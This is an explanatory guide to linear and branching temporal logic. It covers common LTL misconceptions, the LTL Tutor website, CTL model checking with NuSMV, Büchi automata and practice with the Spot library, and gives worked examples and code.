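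*Bad state quantification* means using the wrong operator among F, G and U, or adding one that doesn't belong. A typical case is writing (G red) U blue instead of red U blue. G red means that red stays on forever, so the longer formula holds only if blue is on in the first state, or if red is on forever and blue comes on at some point. The extra G looks harmless because red does have to be on "always" until blue comes on. But a trace with red on for two states, then blue alone for one state, then nothing, satisfies red U blue and violates (G red) U blue.

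The case k = 0 is easy to forget, and the same study contains a small error on this point. Greenman and colleagues describe (G red) U ¬red, a formula that some of their students wrote, as unsatisfiable. But any trace that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because ¬red then holds at k = 0 and G red does not have to hold in any state.

*Weak until* is the belief that x U y allows y never to happen. A separate operator, W, has that meaning, and x W y is equivalent to (x U y) ∨ G x. A trace with the red light always on and the blue light never on satisfies red W blue but violates red U blue. Half of the 57 students and nine of the eleven interviewees showed this misconception, as did two of the researchers. Everyday English encourages it. Someone who says "the robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" has not promised that the battery will ever be full.

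*Exclusive until* is the belief that x U y requires x to stop when y starts. If the red light is on forever and the blue light is on only in the second state, red U blue is true, but the exclusive reading, red U (¬red ∧ blue), is false. English is ambiguous here too. Prasad and colleagues compare the sentence about the dock with "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination". Most people would take the second sentence to mean that the motor then stops, so its formula needs to include ¬on.

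Other misconceptions are less common, or mostly affect beginners. Each row below gives a trace on which the intended and written formulas have different truth values.

| Wrong idea | Intended | Written | Separating trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare fact may come true later | F red | red | off, red, then off forever |
| "And" means "and then" | red ∧ X blue | red ∧ blue | red, blue, then nothing |
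| XXX covers three states | red ∧ X red ∧ XX red | XXX red | off for three states, then red forever |
| G can skip states | blue ∧ G(blue → X ¬blue) ∧ G(¬blue → X blue) | G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) | blue on, off, on, off forever |
| The left of U sees only the part before the switch | green U G ¬green | (G green) U (G ¬green) | green, then off forever |

The near miss for "exactly once" appears in both studies. In the first, twelve of the 57 students, three of the interviewees and two formal-methods researchers assumed that F refers to the first state that fits, and the same assumption turned up in a published robotics paper. In the second, 14 people wrote the near miss itself.

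Four students in the first study made a different mistake by joining two plausible halves, as in (¬red U red) ∧ F(red → X G ¬red). Greenman and colleagues point out that the two halves can refer to different red states. The right half is weaker still, because an implication is true wherever its left side is false, so F(red → X G ¬red) holds if the light is off in any state. A trace where the light is off in the first state and on forever after satisfies the whole answer.

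Some mistakes came from the notation. Students from 2021 onwards wrote LTL in Electrum, an extension of the modelling language Alloy that uses English words as operators. Its word for X was *after*, which some students naturally put between two terms, as in "Red after (not Red)". Electrum reads a space between two terms as "and", so it accepted these formulas but gave them a meaning the students didn't intend. The course renamed the operator *next_state*, and errors seem to have dropped. The Alloy board agreed to allow the implicit "and" only at line breaks, which makes the students' formula a syntax error.

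Greenman and colleagues suspect that people would have avoided some reading errors if the survey had also asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't. Anyone can write two such traces for their own formula in a minute or two. The final survey questions are in the paper's appendix, where learners can try them.

### The LTL Tutor

The same group turned its catalogue of misconceptions into a free website, the LTL Tutor. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues describe it in a paper at the 2025 Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV). The paper has the same title as the talk mentioned above and won a distinguished paper award. The site is meant for people who know basic logic and have perhaps heard a lecture or two on LTL. Users choose the formula that matches an English sentence, or decide whether a trace satisfies a formula.

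The tutor's main idea is in how it makes wrong answers. It starts with a random formula from Spot, a software library for LTL and automata, and rewrites it as someone with a particular misconception would. For the headlight requirement, G(engine → F headlight), it can produce these options:

| Wrong option | Misconception |
|---|---|
| engine → F headlight | implicit G |
| G(engine → headlight) | implicit F (the author leaves out an F) |
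| F(engine → headlight) | bad state quantification |

A random change might swap → for ∧ and give G(engine ∧ F headlight). That is also wrong, but few people would choose it because the sentence contains no "and", and a teacher would learn little from those who did. The tutor's wrong options, by contrast, help diagnose a student's mistake. The tutor can also test whether two LTL formulas are equivalent, so it can discard a rewrite that means the same as the original.

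For trace questions, the tutor uses traces that satisfy the correct formula as right answers and traces that satisfy a rewritten one as wrong answers. After a mistake, it shows the user why the answer is wrong with an example trace. The user can also step through a trace to see when each part of a formula becomes true or false. The tutor keeps an estimate of which misconceptions the user has, giving recent mistakes more weight, and picks later formulas that test those misconceptions. After at least five wrong answers, it shows a short text explaining the most likely misconception and why it is wrong.

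The tutor's published rewriting rule for weak until turns α U β into (α U β) ∧ F β. The two formulas are equivalent, because α U β already guarantees that β eventually holds, so the equivalence test should discard the rewrite. Unless the running software differs from the paper, the tutor never offers a wrong answer aimed at weak until, a misconception that half of the 57 students showed.

By April 2025 about 254 people had used the tutor and answered 2,261 questions, 530 of them (23.4%) wrongly. Implicit G accounted for 28.7% of the wrong answers. A mixed category for people who expect a formula to be stronger than it is, as in the near miss for "exactly once", accounted for 23.6%, and bad state quantification for 19.3%.

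The ranking agrees with the surveys on implicit G, but it isn't an independent measure of what people find hard, because users can only choose among the mistakes the tutor offers, and it offers more of those it predicts they will make. Some wrong answers may also come from confusing wording, because the tutor translates formulas into English by fixed rules. Prasad and colleagues give the example "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which they call confusing and unnatural. The overall error rate isn't comparable with the survey figures either, since choosing a formula from a list is easier than writing one.

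These data also can't show whether users learned anything, because the 2025 paper reports no before-and-after test and no comparison group. The average user answered about nine questions and got two of them wrong. With 530 wrong answers in all, at most 106 users can have reached the five needed to see the explanatory text, so most users never saw the part of the tutor that addresses misconceptions directly.

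The only evaluation so far of whether learners improve as they use the tutor seems to be in the March 2026 slides by Prasad and colleagues. Their statistical model estimates the chance of a correct answer from the number of questions a student has answered, allowing for the difficulty of the formula and the student's starting level. No paper with the results seems to have appeared yet.

Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret. Many users are taking a course at the same time, so lectures and homework could also cause it, and some of it could come from familiarity with the tutor's style of question. A convincing test would give the tutor to a random half of a class, then ask everyone to write formulas unaided.

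## Branching-time logic and how it differs from linear time

An LTL formula describes single runs, so LTL cannot express that something stays possible. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives two examples of such requirements: that "it is possible to recover from any fault", and that the system can return to its initial state from any state it reaches. Neither requires any run to recover or return. Both concern what the system can do from each state, which branching-time logics can express. The best known of these logics is computation tree logic (CTL), named after the tree of all possible futures from a state.

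Farzan uses two drinks machines from Baier and Katoen's book to show what a set of traces leaves out. Both take a coin and then give either soda or beer. After payment, one machine goes to a single state from which it can still give either drink, while the other goes to one of two states, each leading to only one drink. If the labels record only payment, soda and beer, the machines have the same traces and satisfy the same LTL formulas, even though the second machine chooses the drink a step earlier.

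### The definition

CTL formulas are true or false of a state. Merz builds them all from three temporal operators:

```
φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | EX φ | EG φ | E[φ U φ]
```

A path is an infinite sequence of states that follows the moves of the model, and E means "on some path from here".

```
s ⊨ EX φ        if some move from s leads to a state where φ holds
s ⊨ EG φ        if some path from s has φ at every state
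s ⊨ E[φ U ψ]    if some path from s reaches a state where ψ holds,
                and φ holds at every state before it
```

The other operators are abbreviations. A means "on every path from here".

```
EF φ      =  E[true U φ]
AX φ      =  ¬EX ¬φ
AG φ      =  ¬EF ¬φ
AF φ      =  ¬EG ¬φ
A[φ U ψ]  =  AF ψ ∧ ¬E[¬ψ U (¬φ ∧ ¬ψ)]
```

A path from a state s includes s itself, so "eventually" and "always" include the present, as in LTL. A transition system satisfies a formula if all its starting states do.

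The table shows whether some formulas hold in the small system that answers requests. The system goes from idle to asked, may wait there, and returns to idle after answering.

| Formula | idle | asked | answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EX answered | false | true | false |
| AX asked | true | false | false |
| EF answered | true | true | true |
| AF answered | false | false | true |
| EG asked | false | true | false |
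| E[asked U answered] | false | true | true |

At idle, EF answered is true but AF answered is false, because the system can reach an answer but can also wait in asked forever. AG(asked → EF answered) is therefore weaker than "every request gets an answer", since a system can satisfy it without ever answering.

Negation is simpler in CTL than in LTL, where the small system satisfies neither F answered nor ¬F answered. A state satisfies either a CTL formula or its negation, so a model with one starting state does too. In the small system, AF answered fails at idle, so EG ¬answered holds there.

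Every temporal operator in CTL needs its own A or E directly before it, so AG AF p is a CTL formula but A(GF p) is not. The formula AG(pay → AX(EX soda ∧ EX beer)) distinguishes the two drinks machines. It means that one step after payment both drinks are still available, and only the machine with a single state after payment satisfies it.

### The labelling algorithm

To check a CTL formula, the algorithm labels each state with the parts of the formula that hold there, starting with the smallest part. For example, AG EF answered means that the system can reach answered from every reachable state. Writing AG in terms of EF gives ¬EF ¬EF answered, which has five parts. The table shows the set of states where each part holds, first in the original model and then in a faulty one. The faulty model has an extra move from asked to a state called crashed, whose only move is back to itself.

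| Part | Original model | Model with crashed |
|---|---|---|
| answered | answered | answered |
| EF answered | idle, asked, answered | idle, asked, answered |
| ¬EF answered | none | crashed |
| EF ¬EF answered | none | all four |
| ¬EF ¬EF answered | all three | none |

The EF rows require a search. For EF *answered*, the algorithm starts with the set of states where *answered* holds and searches backwards along the moves. It adds *asked* to the set because *asked* has a move to *answered*, then adds *idle* because *idle* has a move to *asked*. The only move into *idle* comes from *answered*, which is already in the set, so the search stops. In the faulty model, the search never reaches *crashed*, because *crashed* has no move to any other state.

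For EF ¬EF answered in the faulty model, the search starts from crashed and adds asked, then idle, then answered. Every state can therefore reach one from which no answer is possible. The final negation leaves the empty set, which doesn't contain the starting state idle, so the formula fails. In the original model, the final set contains idle, so the formula holds.

EG needs a different search. To evaluate AF answered, which is equivalent to ¬EG ¬answered, the algorithm keeps only the states without an answer, idle and asked, and looks for a loop among them. It finds one on asked, then searches backwards from there and adds idle. Both states satisfy EG ¬answered, so AF answered holds only at answered.

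A simple version of the algorithm recomputes a whole set in each round, and Merz gives its worst-case running time as proportional to the length of the formula times the cube of the number of states. The searches above are faster because they look at each move only a fixed number of times. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla gave this method in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*. Its running time is proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model, counting both states and moves.

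LTL checking, like CTL checking, takes time linear in the size of the model, but its worst case is exponential in the length of the formula. Merz notes that specifications tend to be short, so the size of the model is usually a bigger problem than the length of the formula, and state explosion affects both logics.

### What each logic cannot express

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF answered, and the small system is enough to prove it. Deleting the move from asked to answered leaves only the run idle, asked, asked, and so on forever, which was already a run of the original system. Any LTL formula that is true of all the original runs is therefore still true after the deletion. But AG EF answered is true before the deletion and false after it, so no LTL formula can match it on both systems.

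In the other direction, no CTL formula is equivalent to FG p, which means that from some point on p holds forever. The obvious translation puts an A before each operator and gives AF AG p. Merz shows that it fails on this model, which starts in s0:

```
s0 (p)      →  s0
s0 (p)      →  s1
s1 (not p)  →  s2
s2 (p)      →  s2
```

FG p holds because every run either stays in s0 forever, where p is always true, or passes through s1 once and reaches s2, after which p is always true.

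AF AG p requires every run to reach a state where AG p holds. AG p holds only at s2, because p is false at s1 and the system can move from s0 to s1. The run that stays in s0 forever never reaches s2, so AF AG p fails, even though p is true throughout that run.

Replacing AG with EG makes the formula too weak to express FG p. If s1 led back to s0 instead of to s2, AF EG p would hold, because a run can stay in s0 forever and so s0 satisfies EG p. But the run that alternates between s0 and s1 would violate FG p.

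Merz notes in a footnote that two failed translations don't show that every translation fails, and he cites a 1980 paper by Lamport for the proof. One way to prove that FG p has no CTL equivalent is to build, for every n, a pair of models that no CTL formula of length up to n can distinguish, although only one of them satisfies FG p. A CTL equivalent would have some fixed length, so it would be wrong about one model in the pair built for that length.

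| Requirement | LTL | CTL |
|---|---|---|
| p always holds | G p | AG p |
| every p leads to a q | G(p → F q) | AG(p → AF q) |
| p holds infinitely often | GF p | AG AF p |
| from some point on, p holds forever | FG p | none |
| if p holds infinitely often, so does q | GF p → GF q | none |
| a state with p always stays reachable | none | AG EF p |

The last LTL-only row in the table, on p and q, is a common form of fairness assumption. In LTL, one can check a property under a fairness assumption with the single formula "fair → property". CTL can't express the assumption, so CTL model checkers take fairness conditions as a separate input. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both LTL and CTL. It drops the rule that each temporal operator needs its own A or E, so it can express FG p as A(FG p).

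For many everyday requirements, the choice between LTL and CTL makes no difference. LTL is probably easier to start with for requirements about what every run must do, and CTL is the one to use for checking whether the system can still do something.

### Practising with NuSMV and nuXmv

NuSMV checks both logics on the same model, so a learner can test the comparisons above directly. Here is the small system as a NuSMV file:

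```
MODULE main
VAR
  state : {idle, asked, answered};
ASSIGN
  init(state) := idle;
  next(state) := case
    state = idle  : asked;
    state = asked : {asked, answered};
    TRUE          : idle;
  esac;

SPEC AG EF (state = answered)
SPEC AG (state = asked -> AF (state = answered))
LTLSPEC G (state = asked -> F (state = answered))
```

The next state can be any value in the braces, and the `TRUE` line covers the remaining case. `SPEC` introduces a CTL formula and `LTLSPEC` an LTL formula. If the file is called `requests.smv`, the command `NuSMV requests.smv` checks all three specifications. The first is true and the other two are false, and the counterexample is a run that stays in `asked` forever. Adding the line `FAIRNESS state != asked` restricts the check to runs that are outside `asked` infinitely often, and then all three specifications hold.

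*NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial*, by Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues, recommends simulating a model before checking it. The command `NuSMV -int requests.smv` opens an interactive session. There, `go` builds the model, `pick_state -r` picks a random starting state, `simulate -r -k 3` takes three random steps, and `show_traces -v` prints the run. With `-i` in place of `-r`, users choose each state themselves. A few runs often reveal a missing or unwanted transition.

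The tutorial's main example has two processes that share a semaphore, a variable meant to let only one of them into its critical section at a time. NuSMV verifies that they are never both inside. It also finds a counterexample to the claim that process 1 always gets in after requesting entry. In that run, process 1 gets its turns only while process 2 is inside. This can happen even though the model's fairness condition gives both processes infinitely many turns. A useful next step is to add `SPEC AG EF (proc1.state = critical)`, which is true because from every reachable state there is some run in which process 1 gets in, even though on other runs it may wait forever.

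A few things can confuse beginners here:

- The tutorial's printed counterexample has the semaphore as FALSE when process 2 enters the critical section. By the rules of the model it should be TRUE.
- The example uses the keyword `process`, which the developers have discouraged since version 2.5.0 and may remove. For new models it is safer to write the choice of process as an ordinary variable.
- NuSMV can't always print a counterexample for a CTL formula. If EF answered fails, no single run proves it, because the claim is that all runs lack an answer.
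- Contradictory constraints can leave a state with no next state, and then some specifications hold for no good reason. Writing the model with ASSIGN, as above, avoids most of these cases.
- In bounded mode (`-bmc`), NuSMV looks for counterexamples up to a maximum length, 10 by default. Finding none doesn't prove the formula.

For more practice, Wijesuriya's *A Practical Demonstration of the Model Checker NuSMV* gives drawings of transition systems to encode and check. In one exercise, students run bounded checks with different maximum lengths and comment on how the results change.

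Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), a research institute in Trento, Italy, maintains NuSMV and its successor, nuXmv. FBK's *NuSMV* lists no releases between version 2.6.0 in October 2015 and 2.7.0 in October 2024. The next release, described in FBK's *Version 2.7.1* (2025), only fixed compilation on macOS. NuSMV is still maintained but shows few signs of new development. It is open source under the LGPL, which allows commercial use and requires anyone who changes the tool to publish the changes. zChaff, one of the SAT solvers it can use, is for non-commercial use only, so companies would need to use MiniSat instead.

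FBK's newer work goes into nuXmv. According to FBK's *The nuXmv model checker*, it adds stronger SAT-based methods and can also check systems with infinitely many states, such as those with unbounded integers. FBK's *New API and bug fixes* announces a version that other programs can call through a C interface, with a Python wrapper planned. The interface's documentation (FBK, 2026) is dated 2 April 2026. FBK distributes nuXmv only as a compiled program, for academic or non-commercial use. NuSMV has everything someone learning CTL needs, and models written for it are a good start for using nuXmv later.

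### Why CTL helps with PCTL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces A and E with bounds on probability. For example, P≥0.99[F answered] is true of a state if a run from there reaches a state where answered holds with probability at least 0.99. Most of the rest carries over from CTL. Formulas are true of states, each temporal operator needs its own P, and the checker computes the set of states that satisfy each inner formula before the outer one.

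Learners who go straight from LTL to PCTL must learn all of this along with the probability theory. Nested formulas will probably give them the most trouble. P≥0.99[G P≥0.5[F answered]] means that, with probability at least 0.99, a run visits only states from which the chance of reaching answered is at least 0.5. Readers who know the CTL formula AG EF answered will recognise the structure, but readers used to LTL may take the inner part as a claim about the same run. Nobody seems to have tested this on learners, so the advice to study CTL first rests on the similarity between CTL and PCTL.

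## Automata on infinite words and the Spot tools

The CTL algorithm labels each state with the formulas that hold there. LTL model checking uses a different method, because an LTL formula is true or false of a whole run, and one state can lie both on runs that satisfy the formula and on runs that violate it. The usual method turns the formula into an automaton and then searches a graph for a loop.

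### Büchi automata

An ordinary finite automaton reads a word letter by letter and accepts it if the run ends in an accepting state. A trace is infinite, so its run has no final state to check. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite word if some run on that word visits an accepting state infinitely often. *Automata Theory and Model Checking*, Orna Kupferman's chapter in the *Handbook of Model Checking*, represents a Büchi automaton as a tuple (Σ, Q, Q₀, δ, α), where Σ is the set of letters, Q the set of states, Q₀ the starting states, δ the transitions and α the accepting states.

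In model checking, a letter is the set of facts that hold at one moment, so three facts give 2³ = 8 letters. Tools label a single arrow with a condition such as "not a", which covers every letter that meets it, instead of drawing a separate arrow for each letter.

The following automaton accepts the traces that satisfy GF a, which means that a holds infinitely often. It starts in *off*, and *on* is accepting.

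```
off  →  on     if a holds
off  →  off    if not
on   →  on     if a holds
on   →  off    if not
```

The state shows whether a held in the last letter, so the run visits *on* infinitely often exactly when a holds infinitely often.

If an ordinary automaton on finite words has exactly one move from each state for each letter, swapping its accepting and non-accepting states gives an automaton for the opposite property. This does not work in general for automata on infinite words, although students tend to expect it to. Swapping the states in the automaton for GF a gives one that accepts traces on which a is *off* infinitely often. The opposite of GF a is the stronger condition that a is off forever from some point on. A light that blinks forever satisfies both GF a and the swapped version.

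Büchi automata can also express some properties that LTL cannot. Spot (2026), a demonstration notebook for the Spot library, contains the standard example, "a holds at every second position, and anything may happen in between". An automaton that alternates between two states can check this, but no LTL formula over a alone can express it.

### The automata method

A model satisfies a formula φ if all its traces satisfy φ. Equivalently, the model has no trace in common with ¬φ, and this second form is easier to check. Könighofer (2024), in *Automata and LTL Model Checking*, sets out the procedure for students at Graz:

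1. Negate the formula.
2. Translate the negation into a Büchi automaton.
3. Treat the model as an automaton too.
4. Build the product, an automaton that accepts exactly the words both accept.
5. If the product accepts nothing, the model satisfies φ.
6. Otherwise, any word it accepts is a counterexample.

Negating the formula before translating it into a Büchi automaton saves computation, because adding ¬ to a formula takes almost no work, whereas complementing a Büchi automaton can take a great deal.

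As an example, we can check G(asked → F answered) on the small system that answers requests. The negation is F(asked ∧ G ¬answered), which means that at some point a request is made and no answer comes from then on. Two states are enough for its automaton, the initial state q0 and the accepting state q1.

```
q0  →  q0    on any letter
q0  →  q1    on asked
q1  →  q1    on idle or asked
```

In state q0, the automaton has two possible moves when it reads *asked*. Moving to q1 is a guess that no answer will come. If an answer does come, q1 has no move for it and the run fails, but the word can still be accepted because it needs only one successful run. An automaton that can have several runs on the same word is nondeterministic.

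Each state of the product pairs a state of the model with a state of the automaton. At each step the automaton reads the label of the current model state while the model moves on. Starting from (idle, q0), the search finds five pairs:

```
(idle, q0)      →  (asked, q0)
(asked, q0)     →  (asked, q0), (answered, q0),
                   (asked, q1), (answered, q1)
(answered, q0)  →  (idle, q0)
(asked, q1)     →  (asked, q1), (answered, q1)
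(answered, q1)  →  nothing
```

The pair (asked, q1) contains the accepting state and has a move back to itself, so the product accepts a word. The model's half of the run is idle, followed by asked forever. Könighofer writes such a counterexample as v·w^ω, a finite word v followed by endless repetitions of w. People often call it a lasso because of its shape.

If a counterexample exists, a lasso-shaped one does too. The product has finitely many states, so a run that visits accepting states infinitely often must visit one of them twice, and the part between the two visits is a loop that a run can repeat forever. The checker therefore only needs to find an accepting state that is reachable from the start and from itself.

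Deleting the loop on *asked* from the model removes the move from (asked, q1) to itself. The only loop left runs through (idle, q0), (asked, q0) and (answered, q0), none of which is accepting, so the formula holds.

A fairness assumption can also remove the counterexample without changing the model. If we require runs to leave *asked* infinitely often, an accepting loop must contain both q1 and a model state other than *asked*. The loop on (asked, q1) fails the second condition, so no counterexample remains. A generalized Büchi condition requires a run to visit each of several sets of states infinitely often. Tools use it because it can make automata smaller. In an example on Spot's page of basic concepts, an automaton for "infinitely often a and infinitely often b" needs two states with two such sets, but three states with a single set.

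The method considers only infinite runs. If a modelling error makes every run get stuck, the model has no infinite traces, so the product is empty and every formula holds. Checking for deadlocks before verifying any LTL formula is therefore a good habit.

Moshe Vardi and Pierre Wolper proposed the method in 1986. Mukund's *Linear-Time Temporal Logic* (1997) describes it as having recently moved from theory into practice, and adds that checkers save work by constructing the automaton "on-the-fly", only as far as the search needs it. Checkers can build the product the same way, so they can report a shallow error in a model too big to explore fully.

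### From a formula to its automaton

The translation rests on rules that split a formula into a condition on the present letter and a condition on the rest of the trace:

```
a U b  =  b ∨ (a ∧ X(a U b))
F φ    =  φ ∨ X F φ
G φ    =  φ ∧ X G φ
```

Each automaton state stands for a set of formulas that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. In the example, q0 stands for F(asked ∧ G ¬answered). By the rule for F, the automaton can either postpone this formula, which allows any letter and leads back to q0, or satisfy it now, which requires *asked* and leads to q1, where G ¬answered remains for the rest of the trace. By the rule for G, the automaton stays in q1 as long as no answer comes.

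The transitions alone would let a run postpone forever by looping in q0 on every letter. The acceptance condition rules this out because q0 is not accepting. Learners who do the translation by hand often get the transitions right but forget the acceptance condition.

A formula with n parts has up to 2ⁿ sets of parts, which is why the translation to an automaton is exponential in the length of the formula. Demri and Gastin (2012), in *Specification and Verification using Temporal Logics*, aim to present the whole translation in an elementary way. Their chapter is a sensible next step after translating two or three small formulas on paper.

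### Why FG a needs more than a deterministic Büchi automaton

An automaton is deterministic if it has one starting state and, from each state, at most one move on each letter. The formula FG a, which means "from some point on, a always holds", has a simple nondeterministic automaton. It can stay in q0 on any letter, can move to q1 on a letter where a holds, and then stays in q1 only while a holds.

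No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly these traces. *Automata, Games and Verification* (Finkbeiner, 2011) proves this by contradiction in half a page.

- It accepts the trace on which a always holds, so it reaches an accepting state after some number n₀ of letters.
- Now let a hold for n₀ letters, fail once, and hold forever after. The automaton must accept this trace as well. Because it is deterministic, its run begins exactly as before, and it must reach an accepting state again, say n₁ letters after the gap.
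- Insert another gap there, and repeat without end.

The resulting trace has infinitely many positions where a is false, so it does not satisfy FG a. But its run visits accepting states infinitely often, so the automaton accepts it.

The second step needs determinism, because a nondeterministic automaton may use completely different runs for the two traces, and those runs can't be spliced together. The proof doesn't require the automaton to be finite, and Chou (2025) submitted a version, checked by the proof assistant Lean, that also covers infinite automata. For practice, MPRI's *Introduction to Verification* (2011), a Paris exercise sheet, has readers build the nondeterministic automaton before proving impossibility, which makes the role of guessing easier to see. Like FG a, the negated formula in the request example has no deterministic Büchi automaton, and the same proof works with an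 answer inserted at each gap.

Ordinary model checking can use nondeterministic automata, but probabilistic model checking usually can't. Suppose a model makes one step and then tosses a fair coin. An automaton reads the first letter and moves either to a state that accepts only heads next or to one that accepts only tails. One of the two runs succeeds however the coin lands, so the automaton accepts every trace and the correct probability is 1. But in the product of the model and the automaton, the automaton moves before the toss. Either move turns out right with probability ½, so a calculation on the product gives ½. A deterministic automaton has just one run for each trace, so the calculation gives the correct probability.

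FG a has no deterministic Büchi automaton, but its negation, GF ¬a, does. One can therefore compute the probability of GF ¬a and subtract it from 1 to get the probability of FG a. This fails for GF a ∧ FG b, because neither that formula nor its negation has a deterministic Büchi automaton.

The general remedy is a richer acceptance condition. The two-state automaton for GF a also recognizes FG a if it accepts exactly the runs that visit *off* only finitely often. The table lists the usual conditions.

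| Condition | A run is accepting if |
|---|---|
| Büchi | it visits an accepting state infinitely often |
| Generalized Büchi | it visits each of several sets infinitely often |
| Rabin | for at least one pair of sets, it visits the first finitely often and the second infinitely often |
| Streett | for every pair, it visits the first finitely often or the second infinitely often |
| Parity | states carry numbers, and the largest number it meets infinitely often is even |

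Deterministic Rabin, Streett and parity automata can express everything that nondeterministic Büchi automata can. Which one to use depends on the task. In *Owl*, a 2018 paper on a software library of that name, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Sickert associate deterministic parity automata with synthesis, the construction of a system from its specification. For probabilistic model checking of LTL, they call deterministic Rabin automata the textbook approach but prefer two newer kinds, deterministic generalized Rabin automata and limit-deterministic automata.

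A limit-deterministic automaton may have choices at first but none once it has reached an accepting state. The automaton for FG a above is an example. It suits Markov decision processes, which have both free choices and random outcomes, because a policy can stay in q0 until the system reaches a region where the policy can keep a true forever, and then move to q1. The coin automaton is also limit-deterministic, but it still gives the wrong answer because its choice can't be delayed. Tools therefore use special constructions that avoid forcing such a choice.

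A deterministic automaton for an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, although automata for short formulas are usually manageable. LTLf has the same worst case, but its traces are finite, so it needs only ordinary finite automata, without the richer acceptance conditions. A standard construction makes any finite automaton deterministic. Over finite traces, a deterministic automaton for FG a needs only two states.

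### Learning with Spot

Spot is free and open source, and Alexandre Duret-Lutz of the EPITA Research Laboratory in Paris leads its development. The current version seems to be 2.16, which was announced on 3 September and replaced April's 2.15.1 (Spot, 2026). In *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, Duret-Lutz describes how to use Spot in class. He demonstrated it in July at a workshop on tools for teaching logic (TEAL, 2026).

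Beginners should start with the web application, which runs in a browser and needs no installation. It has four tabs.

*Translate* turns a formula into an automaton, with a choice of acceptance conditions. A good first exercise is to draw the automaton for F(asked ∧ G ¬answered) by hand, then enter the formula as `F(asked & G !answered)` and compare the drawing with Spot's automaton.

*Compare* takes two formulas and returns traces that distinguish them, if there are any. It is probably the most useful tab for someone learning to write LTL. For example, `F(blue & X G !blue)` and `!blue U (blue & X G !blue)` are two attempts at "the blue light turns on exactly once". Any trace Spot returns for this pair will have the light on in more than one state, which shows that the first formula is wrong.

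The *Study* tab lists properties of a single formula, including its place in a hierarchy due to Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, which sorts properties by the kind of automaton they need. GF a is a recurrence property, so a deterministic Büchi automaton exists for it, while FG a is a persistence property and has none. The tab also detects formulas that look more complicated than they are. Duret-Lutz's example is a W F b, which is equivalent to G a ∨ F b. It belongs to a simpler class than recurrence, the class its nested operators suggest.

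The same tab tests whether a formula is stutter-invariant, meaning that repeating a letter, or removing a repeat, never changes its truth value. Every formula without X is stutter-invariant. "The light is on in exactly one state" is not, because repeating that state makes it false. When a formula fails the test, the tab shows two traces that prove it. The property matters because model checkers can skip equivalent orders of events only for stutter-invariant formulas.

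*Simplify* rewrites a formula into a shorter equivalent one. It is best left until after trying by hand.

#### A worked example

Duret-Lutz imagines a student who has to find a simpler formula equivalent to (a R (a U b)) W b. Here W is weak until, and a R φ ("a releases φ") means that φ must hold up to and including the first state where a holds, or forever if a never holds.

The student can translate the formula, notice that the automaton looks like the one for a U b, and confirm the guess in the compare tab. That automaton has only two states. It waits while a holds, and as soon as b holds it moves to an accepting state where anything may follow. Alternatively, the student can work in the compare tab throughout and find the chain

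```
(a R (a U b)) W b  =  (a U b) W b  =  a U b
```

The formula a R (a U b) is not equivalent to a U b, as the compare tab will show, although the first step suggests it is. If b alone holds in the first state and nothing holds afterwards, a U b is true but a R (a U b) is false. Since a hasn't yet released a U b, a U b must still hold in the second state, and it doesn't.

The replacement is safe only inside "… W b". If b holds in the first state, the whole formula is true whatever is on the left. In any state before the first b, a U b can hold only if a holds there, and then a releases it immediately, so the two versions agree. A student who only checks the equivalence in Spot misses this, and a teacher can ask for the explanation as the second half of the exercise.

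#### Notebooks, sandbox and command line

Readers who know some Python can go further with Spot's notebooks, which mix explanation, code and drawings of automata. The demonstration notebook for TEAL includes a model-checking function whose three-line body negates the formula, prepares the model, and tests whether the product is empty.

The request example is small enough to write the model itself as a formula:

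```python
import spot

model = spot.translate(
    "idle & G(idle -> !asked & !answered & X asked)"
    "& G(asked -> !idle & !answered & X(asked | answered))"
    "& G(answered -> !idle & !asked & X idle)")

bad = spot.translate("!G(asked -> F answered)")

print(spot.product(model, bad).accepting_word())
```

The last line should print a trace that ends in *asked* forever. Replacing `X(asked | answered)` with `X answered` removes the delay, so there is no trace to print.

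The notebook's own model is a process that raises one of two counters, a or b, as long as both are below 3. The claim to check is that b eventually exceeds 2. Every run gets stuck after at most five steps, so the answer depends on how the tool handles a stuck state. If the tool makes the state repeat forever, the claim fails on the run that raises a three times. If it discards stuck runs, every formula holds. Predicting the answer before running the cell is a useful exercise.

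Installing Spot normally means compiling it, though with version 2.16 Python's installer, pip, can do this from the release file. The online spot-sandbox is a notebook server with Spot and its command-line tools already installed.

Teachers, and people studying alone, can use those tools to generate exercises. In the command below, `randltl` produces an endless supply of random formulas and `ltlfilt` keeps the first five that are equivalent to a U b:

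```
randltl -n-1 a b | ltlfilt --equivalent-to='a U b' -n5
```

Duret-Lutz's paper has a longer version that also excludes X, and its results range from the easy b W (a U b) to (b W (a ∧ F b)) W b, which takes some thought. Other filters find formulas that contain X but are still stutter-invariant, or that belong to a simpler class than they appear to. The tool `autwords`, new in version 2.16, lists lasso-shaped traces that an automaton accepts, which can be used to write questions about reading automata.

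### What Spot leaves to the learner

Spot has no lessons, doesn't mark answers, and can't check whether a formula expresses what the user meant. It can only compare a formula with another formula, so someone has to supply the correct one. The LTL Tutor is more helpful to beginners here because it provides questions and explains mistakes. Spot also doesn't support CTL or the past operators that some textbooks use alongside future ones.

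The documentation is written for readers who already have a task in mind. Spot's *Code Examples* states that it is a work in progress, and most of the notebooks it lists are also used to test the software. The page of basic concepts is the best part for newcomers because it explains words, automata and acceptance conditions informally, with pictures.

Duret-Lutz says that research needs, rather than teaching, currently drive most new features, and he invites instructors to send requests. The release notes support this. Version 2.14, announced in June 2025 (Spot, 2025), added tools for LTLf, and most of the many changes in 2.16 concern synthesis and faster algorithms. Some research features also help students, such as labelling each state of an automaton with the formula it represents. His paper is a demonstration and reports no results from classes, so there is no evidence yet on how much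 students learn with Spot.

Readers also need to learn the theory behind Spot elsewhere. Esparza and Blondin's is the best free book for this. *Automata, Games, and Verification* (Finkbeiner, Klein and Salzmann, 2015) is a free set of lecture notes that reaches Büchi automata on page 5 and continues towards synthesis. The notes include a warning that they may contain errors.

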